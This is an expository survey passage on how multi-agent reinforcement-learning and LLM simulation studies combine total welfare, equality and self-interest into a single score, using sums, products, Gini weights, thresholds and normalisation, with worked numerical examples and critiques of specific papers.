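The more serious problem is that these experiments compare whole societies. Two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma also do better than two defectors, but each cooperator would gain by defecting. To show that self-gain and total welfare converge, a study would have to put an egoist among utilitarians and find that it did worse than its neighbours. Hegde and colleagues compared agents within a society in this way and found that unethical agents gained at first but were less prosperous in the long run.

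Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed egoists and utilitarians, varying the proportions in steps of 1%. Once about 40% of the agents were utilitarian, population and total wealth moved towards the levels of a fully utilitarian society, and average wealth began to fall. These figures cover both types together, so they can't show which type fared better.

The egoists were also short-sighted, because the decision rule gives estimated future rewards only half the weight of immediate ones. An egoist with more foresight might avoid killing its trading partners or stripping the land, so impatience may have partly caused the collapse. The experiments varied selfishness but kept this discount fixed.

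Even in the utilitarian societies, a high total could come at the expense of the worst off. Agents consider the welfare of a neighbour facing death, but their combined gain can outweigh its loss. After the violent early period, utilitarian societies had a slightly higher death rate than the others, which the researchers attribute partly to such decisions. They acknowledge that utilitarianism is commonly criticised for allowing this kind of trade-off.

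Whether greed destroys a society also depends on the society's environment. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, in *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, gave some greedy agents a basic income of one unit of sugar and one of spice per step. They then made conflict more likely by adding a fourth tribe, which gave agents more potential victims, or by letting killers keep more of what their victims owned. The table shows how many of 200 societies died out.

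| Tribes | Maximum loot | Greedy | Greedy with basic income | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

With three tribes and little loot, a small outside income made greed almost harmless to a society's survival. With four tribes and the same loot, greedy societies with an income had larger populations on average than utilitarian ones, but the utilitarians received no income, and the greedy societies' income came at no one's expense. Adding one more unit of loot wiped out most of the greedy societies.

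The utilitarian agents also had a higher happiness score, which combined conflict, family, health, friends and wealth. Part of that lead arises because the score deducts points from agents that kill.

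## Formulas that combine the measures

Combining several measures into one number means deciding how large a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. Researchers usually add the measures, multiply them or set a minimum standard for each. Some use the result to judge agents, and others use it as the reward agents learn from.

### Weighted sums

The simplest sum adds other-gain to self-gain at a discount. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents whose reward was

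own reward + η × sum of the other agents' rewards.

Of the values of η tested between 0 and 2 in five-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest, 0.85 gave the highest total in both games. At that value, an apple that somebody else eats is worth 85% as much to an agent as one it eats itself, so who eats the apples makes little difference to the agent. In Cleanup, every solution with a total above 20 left at least one agent with no reward.

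A sum can also count inequality as a cost. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known formula of this kind in 1999:

utility = own payoff − α × (total amount by which others are ahead) ÷ (N − 1) − β × (total amount by which the agent is ahead) ÷ (N − 1).

The first penalty is for having less than others and the second is for having more. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) compares them to envy and guilt. In the group with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the agent with 3 is 3 behind the richest agent and a total of 3 ahead of the two poorer ones. Dividing each total by the number of other agents, also 3, gives 1. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the agent's utility is therefore 3 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 2.1.

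In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets a utility of 4 − 3β from exploiting a cooperator and 3 from cooperating with it, so it cooperates if its β is above 1/3. Against a defector, it gets 1 − 3α from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects whatever its α. Two agents with enough guilt (β above 1/3) therefore face something like a Stag Hunt, in which each wants to cooperate if the other does.

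Envy can make outcomes worse. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent whose neighbour won't ring the electricity company gets 2 − 3α if it rings and 1 if both stay in the dark. If α is above 1/3, it prefers not to ring, although ringing would make both of them better off.

Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to Cleanup and Harvest, where agents rarely collect apples at the same moment. They compared running totals of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards count for less, instead of single rewards. Demir and colleagues later used the same kind of score. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05.

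Such a small β would not stop an agent from exploiting a cooperator in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since 4 − 0.15 is still more than 3. In the longer games, however, the penalty applies at every step until the agent's lead has faded. Suppose running scores shrink by 2% per step and one agent collects an apple while the others collect nothing. Its lead is 1 at first, then 0.98, then 0.96, and these leads eventually add up to 50. With a β of 0.05, the penalties add up to 2.5 (before discounting), which is more than the reward of 1 for the apple.

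Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where it led agents to clean the river without punishment, provided enough of them had it. It helped only a little in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent out of five was enough to improve results, because it punished agents that took too many apples.

Punishment was attractive because α was large. Agents in these games can fire a beam that lowers their own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Suppose one agent is 60 ahead and the other four are level. For an envious agent among the four with an α of 5, the gap lowers its utility by 5 × 60 ÷ 4 = 75. If it fires at the leader, the gap falls to 11, but it is now also 1 behind each of the other three. The envy penalty falls to 5 × 14 ÷ 4 = 17.5, so after subtracting 1 for the shot, the agent's utility is 56.5 higher, while total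 welfare is 51 lower.

### Between a sum and a product

Wei and colleagues' blend of altruism and fairness can act as a weighted sum, as a product or as something in between. For two agents with positive rewards, the formula is

utility = (α × own reward^ρ + (1 − α) × other's reward^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, so it has a different meaning than in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The parameter ρ determines how much inequality lowers the utility. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches a product of the two rewards, each raised to the power of its weight. The table compares three ways of dividing 5 units, using the α of 0.3 that Wei and colleagues use.

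| ρ | Own 4, other 1 | Own 1, other 4 | 2.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 1.90 | 3.10 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.73 | 2.94 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Close to 0 (product) | 1.52 | 2.64 | 2.50 |
| −1 | 1.29 | 2.11 | 2.50 |

Wei and colleagues write that agents with a ρ of 0 don't consider inequality, but by their formula this is true of agents with a ρ of 1. They set ρ to 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. At both settings, an agent would rather get 1 while its partner gets 4 than share equally, because it gives its partner's reward more than twice the weight of its own. Both agents favoured each other in this way, which probably contributed to the high equality in the results.

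In Cleanup, as α fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the agents did more cleaning and shared it more evenly, but when α was extremely small, both rewards and labour became much less equal. Lowering ρ made rewards and labour more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning much. In Harvest with five agents, varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference. A ρ of −10 improved the results but did not fully prevent overharvesting.

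Wei and colleagues' agents apply the formula to future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents react to the rewards everyone has recently received. Using future rewards suits games in which temporary inequality can lead to a fair result, but it makes the agents' learning noisier when their actions have little effect on what others earn.

### The same two rewards, added and multiplied

Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, used both a sum and a product in a simulated neighbourhood that shares electricity. Each agent manages a household, an office or a school and decides how much energy to consume, store, buy, sell or give away. One reward is for avoiding over-consumption by the neighbourhood, and another is for the agent's own comfort, meaning how well it meets its building's energy needs. The two combined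 rewards are

0.8 × over-consumption reward + 0.2 × comfort

and

over-consumption reward × comfort.

Each reward has a trivial solution when used alone. An agent can avoid over-consumption by consuming nothing, or make itself comfortable by consuming as much as possible.

Chaput and colleagues chose the product as the stricter test, because a good result on one reward cannot make up for a bad result on the other. With rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.09. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.26 if the first reward has the larger weight and 0.74 if the second does.

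The two formulas can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent's comfort is c, the share of its needs that it meets, and its over-consumption reward is 1 − c. The weighted sum is then 0.8 − 0.6c, which is highest when the agent consumes nothing. The product, c(1 − c), is highest when the agent meets half its needs. In general, when one reward falls steadily as the other rises, a weighted sum is highest at one extreme unless the weights exactly balance, while a product is highest somewhere in the middle.

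The trade-off in the simulation was less harsh than this. Chaput and colleagues' own algorithm, QSOM, groups similar situations and similar actions, and learns which group of actions works best in each group of situations. In the small neighbourhood with average daily needs, it scored 0.91 on the sum and 0.85 on the product. Consuming nothing would score at most 0.8 on the sum, so the agents had found a better strategy. The same behaviour can produce both scores, since two rewards of 0.92 have a weighted sum of 0.92 and a product of 0.85.

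A variant called QDSOM, designed to adapt more easily to change, scored 0.87 and 0.82. QSOM also did better in the larger neighbourhood and with needs that varied over the year, though its lead over DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, was sometimes not statistically significant.

Neither formula includes equality. Chaput and colleagues measured it separately by applying the Hoover index to the agents' comfort. They included equality in a combined reward only when testing whether agents could adapt to changing values. In the harder of these tests, the reward measured only over-consumption for the first 2,000 steps, then the average of over-consumption and equality, and after 6,000 steps the average of over-consumption, equality and comfort. QSOM scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on this test, depending on the neighbourhood.

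### Total welfare multiplied by equality

Jaques and colleagues turned to a product after finding that the total could rise for a bad reason. In some runs of Harvest, one of the five agents failed to learn and collected no apples. This left fewer agents to strip the orchard, so the others could harvest sustainably more easily and the total was very high. In their main results, Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done. As an alternative, they multiplied the total by equality:

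score = total reward × (1 − Gini coefficient).

Multiplying the total payoff by equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) can still rank a run with a failed learner above one in which every agent is competent. Suppose five competent agents would collect 100 apples each, for a score of 500. If one agent fails and collects nothing while the other four collect equal shares, the Gini coefficient is 0.2 and equality is 0.8. If those four collect 150 apples each, the total rises to 600 but the score falls to 480. If they collect 160 each, the score is 512, which is higher than when all five are competent. The same happens whenever the failure raises the total by more than 25%. The minimum payoff would be 0 in every such run.

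Jaques and colleagues wanted to evaluate agents that had learned from a reward containing none of the four measures. This reward was for influencing other agents. After each action, an agent estimated how much that action changed another agent's likely behaviour, compared with the average over the alternative actions. In a separate test, one agent could release another from a box. Agents with the influence reward did so in 88% of trials, while ordinary agents never did.

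Three versions of the influence agents beat ordinary agents on total reward. Each beat the published result for inequity-averse agents in one game but not in the other. The basic version, for example, scored 1,073 against 750 in Harvest but 190 against 275 in Cleanup. When Jaques and colleagues multiplied total reward by equality, the influence agents still beat both ordinary agents and otherwise similar agents without the influence reward. The agents had not trained on this product, so their high scores could not have come from optimising it directly.

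*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) compares tax systems by multiplying equality by productivity. In its simulation, agents gather wood and stone, trade them and earn coins by building houses. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, with the same rates for everyone. The agents and the planner both learn by trial and error, so they adapt to each other. The agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods.

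The planner's taxes achieved a 16% better trade-off, measured as equality multiplied by productivity, than taxes based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's work, which were the strongest of the conventional systems in the comparison. The planner's taxes had a higher top rate and gave larger net subsidies to people with low incomes. But very different societies could produce the same 16% gain. Equality could be 16% higher with the same productivity, 29% higher with productivity down by 10%, or 20% lower with productivity up by 45%. The planner also had an advantage because it learned to improve this trade-off, whereas Saez's taxes come from a general theory.

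In experiments with human participants, the planner's taxes did about as well as Saez's on equality and productivity combined, but better on a sum of welfare that gives more weight to people with lower incomes. These two ways of favouring the poor can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same taxes. For example, if payoffs are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and each agent's weight is proportional to one divided by its payoff, then weights that add up to 1 are 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08, and the weighted sum is 2. The product of total and equality for the same group is 8.

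### What the product measures

The product of total welfare and equality looks like a compromise between two values, but it also has a simpler meaning. For two agents with payoffs a and b, multiplying the two-agent form of equality by the total, a + b, gives

(a + b) − |a − b| = 2 × the lower payoff.

Payoffs of 4 and 8 therefore score 8, as do payoffs of 4 and 800. Ranking pairs by this product is the same as ranking them by their smaller payoff, which is the maximin rule.

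For larger groups, rank the agents from the poorest (i = 1) to the richest (i = N). In the sum of all the gaps between agents, the agent at rank i is ahead of i − 1 others and behind N − i others. Its payoff therefore counts (i − 1) − (N − i) = 2i − N − 1 times, or twice that if the sum includes each pair from both sides. The Gini coefficient is then

G = sum of (2i − N − 1) × payoff of agent i ÷ (N × total).

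Multiplying 1 − G by the total cancels the total in the divisor, which leaves a weighted sum of the payoffs:

total × (1 − G) = sum of (2N − 2i + 1)/N × payoff of agent i.

The rescaled Gini coefficient divides by N − 1 instead of N, which changes the weights to 2(N − i)/(N − 1). The table shows both sets of weights for five agents.

| Rank | Weight, plain Gini | Weight, rescaled Gini |
|---|---|---|
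| 1 (poorest) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 (richest) | 0.2 | 0 |

With the plain coefficient, a unit for the poorest of five agents counts nine times as much as a unit for the richest. With the rescaled one, the richest agent's gains have no weight as long as it stays the richest. In both cases, a unit for the middle agent counts as much as it would in an ordinary total.

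The weights depend only on the order of the agents. Taking one unit from the richest of four agents and giving it to the poorest raises the plain product by 1.5, whether the richest is ahead by 5 or by 5,000, as long as the order doesn't change. The product therefore differs from the Priority View, where the weights depend on absolute levels. It also differs from maximin when the group is large. Among 100 agents, the poorest has a weight of 1.99 and the next poorest 1.97, so helping either is almost equally good.

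Sen's welfare function is closely related to this product. Amartya Sen proposed in the 1970s to judge a country's income by its average multiplied by 1 − G. For the group with 1, 2, 3 and 6, this is 3 × 0.667 = 2, and the product that uses the total is four times as large. The two measures always rank outcomes the same way if the number of agents is fixed, but they can disagree if agents are born or die, for the same reason that total and average welfare can.

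Sen's function, the mean multiplied by 1 − G, equals the average lower payoff of two agents drawn at random with replacement. With the rescaled coefficient, the same is true if the two agents must be different. In the group of four, the lower payoffs in the six possible pairs are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 1.67. This matches the mean of 3 multiplied by the rescaled equality of 0.56.

This reading shows why the product can't fall when one agent's payoff rises and no other payoff changes. The lower payoff in any pair either rises or stays the same, so the average can't fall, even if the agent overtakes others. The product therefore avoids the levelling-down objection. In the two-agent form, payoffs of 2 and 6 score 4, while payoffs of 1 and 1 score 2.

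The two versions of the Gini coefficient can still rank outcomes differently. Payoffs of 3 and 3 score 6 with either version. Payoffs of 2 and 7 score 6.5 with the plain coefficient and 4 with the rescaled one, so only the plain version ranks the unequal pair higher. Jaques and colleagues use the plain coefficient. They give its range as 0 to 1, but with five agents it cannot exceed 0.8, so a group in which one agent takes everything still scores a fifth of its total. Wei and colleagues use the rescaled coefficient but report equality and total reward separately.

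There is also a direct link to inequity aversion. If every agent in a group has the same α and β, adding up their utilities by Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives

total × (1 − (α + β) × rescaled Gini).

When α and β add up to 1, this weighted sum equals the product. When they add up to more than 1, the richest agent's weight is negative. With Hughes and colleagues' values of 5 and 0.05, the sum of utilities falls by 4.05 for every unit the richest agent gains. They used the formula only as a reward for agents to learn from. As a score for a whole society, it would favour levelling down, because the score would rise when the richest agent lost and nobody else gained.

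### When the guarantee fails

The argument about pairs works only if total welfare and equality are calculated from the same payoffs. Suppose two agents get 100 each in the first round and 1 each in the second. The total is 202 and equality is 1 in both rounds, so the product is also 202. If one agent gets 3 in the second round instead of 1, equality in that round drops to 0.5 and the average over the two rounds drops to 0.75. The total rises to 204 but the product falls to 153, even though one agent gained and nobody lost. If equality is calculated from the cumulative payoffs of 103 and 101, the product stays at 202.

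Jaques and colleagues' formula for the Gini coefficient has a time index on each reward, as if it applied to a single step, but they describe the result as the inequality of returns, which are rewards added up over time. Repeating the calculation therefore requires using returns, not single-step rewards.

An economic simulation may have the same problem if it measures productivity by what agents produce and equality by what they have left after spending. Suppose two agents produce 100 units each and have 5 and 15 left. Equality is 0.5, so productivity times equality is 200 × 0.5 = 100. If the second agent produces another 10 units and saves them all, productivity rises to 210 but equality falls to 0.33, and the result drops to 70.

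Leaving the dead out of the equality figure causes a worse error. In the earlier example of a fatal theft among agents with 100, 100 and 25 units of health, the product rises from 175 to 212.5 if equality covers only the survivors, but falls to 141.7 if the dead agent counts as having 0.

Negative totals are another problem, and they can easily occur in games where agents fine each other. If researchers keep equality between 0 and 1, a group with a total of −10 and perfect equality scores −10, while a group with the same total and an equality of 0.5 scores −5, so the less equal group scores higher. The original Gini formula avoids this, even though its equality figures make no sense for such payoffs. For one-sided cooperation in the standard donation game, where equality was −2, the total is 1 and the product is −2, which is twice the lower payoff of −1, as it should be.

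### Thresholds

Researchers can also set a standard for each measure and call an outcome good if it meets every standard. *Trust-ya* (Huang, Jung and colleagues, 2021) does this for a betting game in which three or more players draw coins from a central pile. In each round, a player either takes a few coins or gives them to another player, who can gamble with them. Large stakes bring disproportionately large winnings, so the group does best by backing one player. But that player decides how to share the winnings and may keep everything.

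An outcome falls in the "good" region if total earnings are within 20% of the maximum possible and the Gini coefficient is at most 0.2. The worst region has earnings of half the maximum and a Gini coefficient of at least 0.5.

Huang and colleagues tested groups of identical simulated players. When all players took coins for themselves in every round, earnings were equal but low. When they gave everything to one randomly chosen player who never gambled or shared, the group did badly on both measures. The best result came when the chosen player gambled everything and shared the winnings evenly.

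Players could also buy status symbols, which had no value in the game but were visible to everyone. Simulated players that backed whoever had the most symbols did poorly if they all bought one every round, because nobody stood out. If they bought one only after receiving someone's backing, a leader emerged and the group earned a lot with little inequality. In trials with people, one player typically ended up with about a quarter of the wealth.

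Thresholds are easy to understand, and a very good result on one measure can't offset a bad result on another. But a small difference near a threshold can decide the outcome. If the maximum is 100, earnings of 80 with a Gini coefficient of 0.20 are good, while earnings of 100 with a coefficient of 0.21 are not. The product of total and equality ranks them the other way round, at 64 and 79.

A gain for one player can also stop an outcome from counting as good. Suppose four players have 12 coins each and a fifth has 32. The total is 80 and the Gini coefficient is exactly 0.2, so the outcome just counts as good. If the richest player wins one more coin, the coefficient rises to 0.207 and the outcome no longer does, even though no player has lost anything.

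The standard for inequality is also lenient enough to allow outcomes in which one player gets nothing. Huang and colleagues use the plain Gini coefficient. If one of five players gets nothing and the other four have 20 each, the coefficient is again 0.2 and the total is 80, so this outcome also counts as good. If one player in a group of eight gets nothing and the others have equal shares, the coefficient is only 0.125. Ruling out such results would require adding a threshold for the minimum payoff.

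### Several principles in one agent

A last approach combines the results of checks based on several ethical principles, instead of combining the measured quantities. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) presents a method called PriENE, which uses the same kind of berry-gathering simulation as RAWL·E. After each action, the agent checks whether total well-being has gone up (utilitarianism), whether the lowest well-being has gone up (maximin), and whether everyone is closer to the average (egalitarianism). Each check produces a signal for better, worse or unchanged, and the agent adds the mean of the signals to its ordinary reward, which represents egoism.

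The table shows how this works for two agents whose well-being starts at 2 and 6, if the signals are 1, −1 and 0.

| Change from 2, 6 | Total | Minimum | Equality | Mean signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 3, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| To 3, 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| To 2, 7 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| To 2, 100 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| To 1, 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |

Levelling down to 1 and 1 gets a negative signal, as most people would want. But like Jaffe's four classes, the signals record only the direction of a change, so a gain of 94 for the better-off agent has the same effect as a gain of 1. Both are Pareto improvements, yet neither earns any credit, while halving the better-off agent's well-being to raise the other's by 1 does.

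In Woodgate and Ajmeri's experiment, each agent could collect berries of only one colour, and some colours were more plentiful than others. The researchers compared a PriENE society with four societies whose agents each followed a single principle. They ran 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. The last column is the average total multiplied by one minus the average Gini coefficient, so it only approximates the average product.

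| Society | Gini | Lowest | Highest | Total | Steps survived | Total × equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 69.12 | 95.08 | 39.4 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 77.14 | 100.55 | 40.1 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 79.51 | 106.20 | 46.1 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 65.82 | 94.83 | 40.8 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 78.64 | 106.85 | 49.5 |

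Woodgate and Ajmeri point out that PriENE did better than each principle on that principle's own measure, with less inequality than the egalitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian society. But the single principles were not strong on their own measures. The maximin society had the highest total, and the egalitarian society had the highest minimum. PriENE came first only on inequality, by 0.01, and on survival, by less than one step. These results are preliminary and don't include a measure of how much the episodes varied, so such narrow leads may be due to chance.

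PriENE's advantage is clearer on the product, where it scores about 7% higher than the maximin society and more than 20% higher than the others. It wasn't trained on this product, though three of its signals concern closely related quantities.

The method also has a problem with deaths, because its formulas cover only living agents. If the poorest agent starves, the lowest well-being rises and the survivors are usually closer to their average. In the example of 100, 100 and 25, losing the third agent would make the maximin and egalitarian signals positive and the utilitarian signal negative, for a mean of 0.33. Unless the program handles deaths separately, an agent that acts at that moment gets a reward for its neighbour's death. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention other ways of combining the signals, such as making the overall signal negative if any one of them is negative. That rule would turn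 the reward into a penalty here, because the total has fallen. But it would also penalise the agent for a change from 2 and 6 to 2 and 7, because the egalitarian signal is negative there.

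## Units, weights and double counting

Even when researchers fully agree on what matters, the score they build may not reflect it. Measures may overlap or have different units, and a good result on one can hide a very bad result on another.

### Counting the same gain twice

Total welfare is self-gain plus other-gain, so a score that includes all three counts every gain twice. With weights a, b and c,

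a × self-gain + b × other-gain + c × total = (a + c) × self-gain + (b + c) × other-gain.

Suppose a researcher wants gains to others to count three times as much as gains to the agent itself, and total welfare to count most. The weights are 0.1 for self-gain, 0.3 for other-gain and 0.6 for the total. Because the total is the sum of both gains, its weight is added to each of theirs. Self-gain then has a weight of 0.7 and other-gain 0.9, so gains to others count only about 1.3 times as much. This changes the sign of the score for the profitable theft, in which the thief gains 2 and the victim loses 1. Self-gain and other-gain contribute 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, but the total contributes 0.6, so the theft scores 0.5.

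Weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.7 would give every act the same score, although they seem to ignore self-gain. Debating whether to weight self-gain at 0.1 or 0 therefore makes sense only if the weight on the total is fixed. The simplest solution is to leave out the total and state the two effective weights.

Some double counting is deliberate. Adding the minimum payoff to total welfare counts the worst-off agent's payoff twice and everyone else's once, which is a reasonable way to give that agent priority.

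Measures can also overlap even when none is a sum of the others. GovSim, the simulation behind *Cooperate or Collapse*, has language models fish from a shared stock for up to 12 months. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told the models how they regarded one another, for example with affection or hostility. They merged GovSim's five measures into one score by dividing each by its theoretical maximum, reversing those for which lower is better, and taking a weighted average. Survival time, survival rate and avoiding over-usage each have a weight of 2/8, and gain and equality each have 1/8.

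Survival time is the number of months the stock lasts, and survival rate is the share of runs that reach month 12. Extending every run from 10 months to 11 raises the score by about 2 points out of 100. Extending every run from 11 months to 12 adds another 2 points for survival time and 25 for survival rate, so the last month is worth 13 times as much as any other, even before counting the extra fish.

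The weights given to equality and sustainability can decide which of two groups ranks higher. Suppose a fish stock doubles after each monthly harvest, up to a limit of 100, so a group can take 50 every month without depleting it. In one group of three, a single agent takes all 50 every month. Another group shares 50 equally for ten months, then divides the whole stock in month 11 and has nothing left. Both groups catch 600 over the year.

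| Measure | One agent takes everything | Equal shares, then collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | 1 | 0.92 |
| Survival rate | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding over-usage | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gain | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Equality | 0.33 | 1 |
| Combined score | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Combined score without survival rate | 0.76 | 0.93 |

These figures count an agent as over-using the stock if it takes more than a third of the sustainable harvest. (The published formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. By that standard, three agents could take 33 each from a stock of 100 and destroy it without any over-usage.)

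Shen and colleagues chose the weights to emphasise sustainability, and readers who care mainly about the fish may accept the ranking. But readers can't tell from the weights how much the score depends on the final month, or that a group can still score 82 out of 100 when one agent takes everything.

The combined score also makes changes harder to interpret. In groups of three, GPT-4.1 scored over 80 points higher when all relations were positive than when all were negative. Gain and equality are worth at most 25 points together, so most of this increase must have come from survival and restraint. Qwen-3-32B scored 24.7 points higher when its agents were told to like one another (95% confidence interval −13.7 to 63.4), and a change of that size could have come from several combinations of measures.

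### The unit of payoff

Suppose a score adds total welfare to equality, using the two-agent form. Payoffs of 4 and 1 score 5 + 0.4 = 5.4, and payoffs of 2 and 2 score 4 + 1 = 5, so the unequal pair ranks higher. Halving every payoff reverses the ranking, because the unequal pair then scores 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.9 and the equal pair scores 2 + 1 = 3. Yet the researcher may only have switched from counting single apples to counting apples in twos.

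Changing the unit of payoff changes the total but not the equality term. If we multiply the payoffs by k, the unequal pair scores 5k + 0.4 and the equal pair scores 4k + 1, so the unequal pair ranks higher when k is above 0.6. When k is 100, the scores are 500.4 and 401, and equality hardly affects them.

The length of the game has the same effect. If two agents receive 4 and 1 in each of 1,000 rounds, their total is 5,000, but equality is still 0.4. A weight on equality that worked in a short game can therefore have a negligible effect in a longer one.

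The weight on equality is an exchange rate between equality and payoff. A weight of 1 means that going from complete inequality to complete equality is worth one unit of payoff, so the weight can't be interpreted until the researcher defines that unit. Doubling all the payoffs requires doubling the weight to keep the same trade-off.

Multiplying the total by equality avoids this problem. The products are 2 and 4 with the original payoffs and 1 and 2 when the payoffs are halved, so the equal pair ranks higher both times. If the number of agents is fixed, adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the ranking either. The product is a weighted sum of payoffs whose weights add up to the number of agents, so the constant raises every outcome's product by the same amount.

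### Rescaling by the best and worst results

Researchers often deal with different units by normalising the measures, which means rescaling them to a common range. A common method gives the worst observed result 0 and the best 1:

rescaled value = (value − worst) ÷ (best − worst).

The drawback is that every score then depends on which results are compared. In the table below, the score is the rescaled total plus the rescaled equality. The first score is calculated by comparing outcomes A, B and C, and the second also includes D.

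| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Equality | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| B | 3, 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| C | 5, 1 | 6 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.05 |
| D | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

Adding D moves B above A in the ranking, even though D is the worst outcome on both measures. The totals originally ranged from 6 to 8, so A's lead of 2 was worth a full point. With D they range from 1 to 8, and the same lead is worth only 0.29. B's lead in equality shrinks much less, from 0.75 to 0.50. On a leaderboard that used this method, one very bad new model could change the order of two models that nobody had retested.

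Fixed limits, such as the theoretical maximums that Shen and colleagues used, prevent this, but they can give totals too little weight if the results cover only a small part of the possible range. If totals could reach 1,000 but always fall between 90 and 100, the rescaled totals differ by at most 0.01, and almost every comparison will depend on equality.

In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions using ten voting methods, some of which choose the winner partly by lottery. They measured welfare by the average utility, the lowest utility, and the average multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. To compare different decisions, they gave the worst option on the ballot 0 and the best option 1.

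On the last two measures, a lottery can do much better than the best option. Suppose option X gives two voters utilities of 1 and 0.1, and option Y gives them 0 and 1. The lowest utility is 0.1 with X and 0 with Y. Tossing a coin gives expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.55, so the lowest is 0.5 and the rescaled value is 5. Heitzig and Simmons often got very large values like this, so they added a second rescaling,

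2r ÷ (1 + r),

where r is the first rescaled value. This keeps 0 and 1 where they are and never exceeds 2.

But the second rescaling can change which method does better on average. Suppose one voting method gets values of 0.5 and 9 in two decisions, and another gets 2 both times. The first method has the higher average, 4.75 compared with 2. After the second rescaling, the averages are 1.23 and 1.33, so the second method is ahead. Heitzig and Simmons reported the original measures as well as both rescaled versions, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the scale.

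### Compensation and the Social Welfare Function benchmark

Even with well-chosen units, a sum lets a good result on one measure make up for a collapse on another, so Chaput and colleagues also tested a product. In 2010 the United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income, from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. A geometric mean makes it harder for a strong result to offset a weak one.

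*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a product for this reason. Its benchmark tests how a language model distributes work by having it assign questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models with different abilities. Each question stands for a job opportunity, so a smaller model that gets more questions counts as better off, whether or not it answers them correctly.

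The questions come from two existing tests, one of mathematics and one of finding and combining facts. Shi and colleagues sorted them into 63 sets of 50, grouping questions that tended to favour the same recipients. This grouping creates a lasting conflict between giving the work to the best recipients and sharing it out. If a recipient fails, the allocator can give the question to another, so a set takes about 100 rounds. The allocator sees the recipients' ratings at the start and updated efficiency and fairness figures after every round.

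A correct answer earns 1, and its cost is proportional to its length. Efficiency is the return on investment, or total earnings divided by total costs. Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient for the number of questions each recipient got. The score is

(1 − Gini coefficient) × return on investment.

Shi and colleagues also tested four simple rules. One picks a recipient at random, and another picks the recipient who has had the fewest questions. An efficiency rule chooses among the few recipients with the highest returns so far, and a hybrid rule chooses among the top six. The table shows results from the October 2025 version of the study for the rules and some of the 20 language models.

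| Allocator | Fairness | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 (5th) | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-4.1 (6th) | 0.483 | 61.65 | 27.59 |
| Grok-4 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
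| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Hybrid rule | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in July 2026. It also covers 20 models and reaches the same main conclusions, but individual scores may differ.

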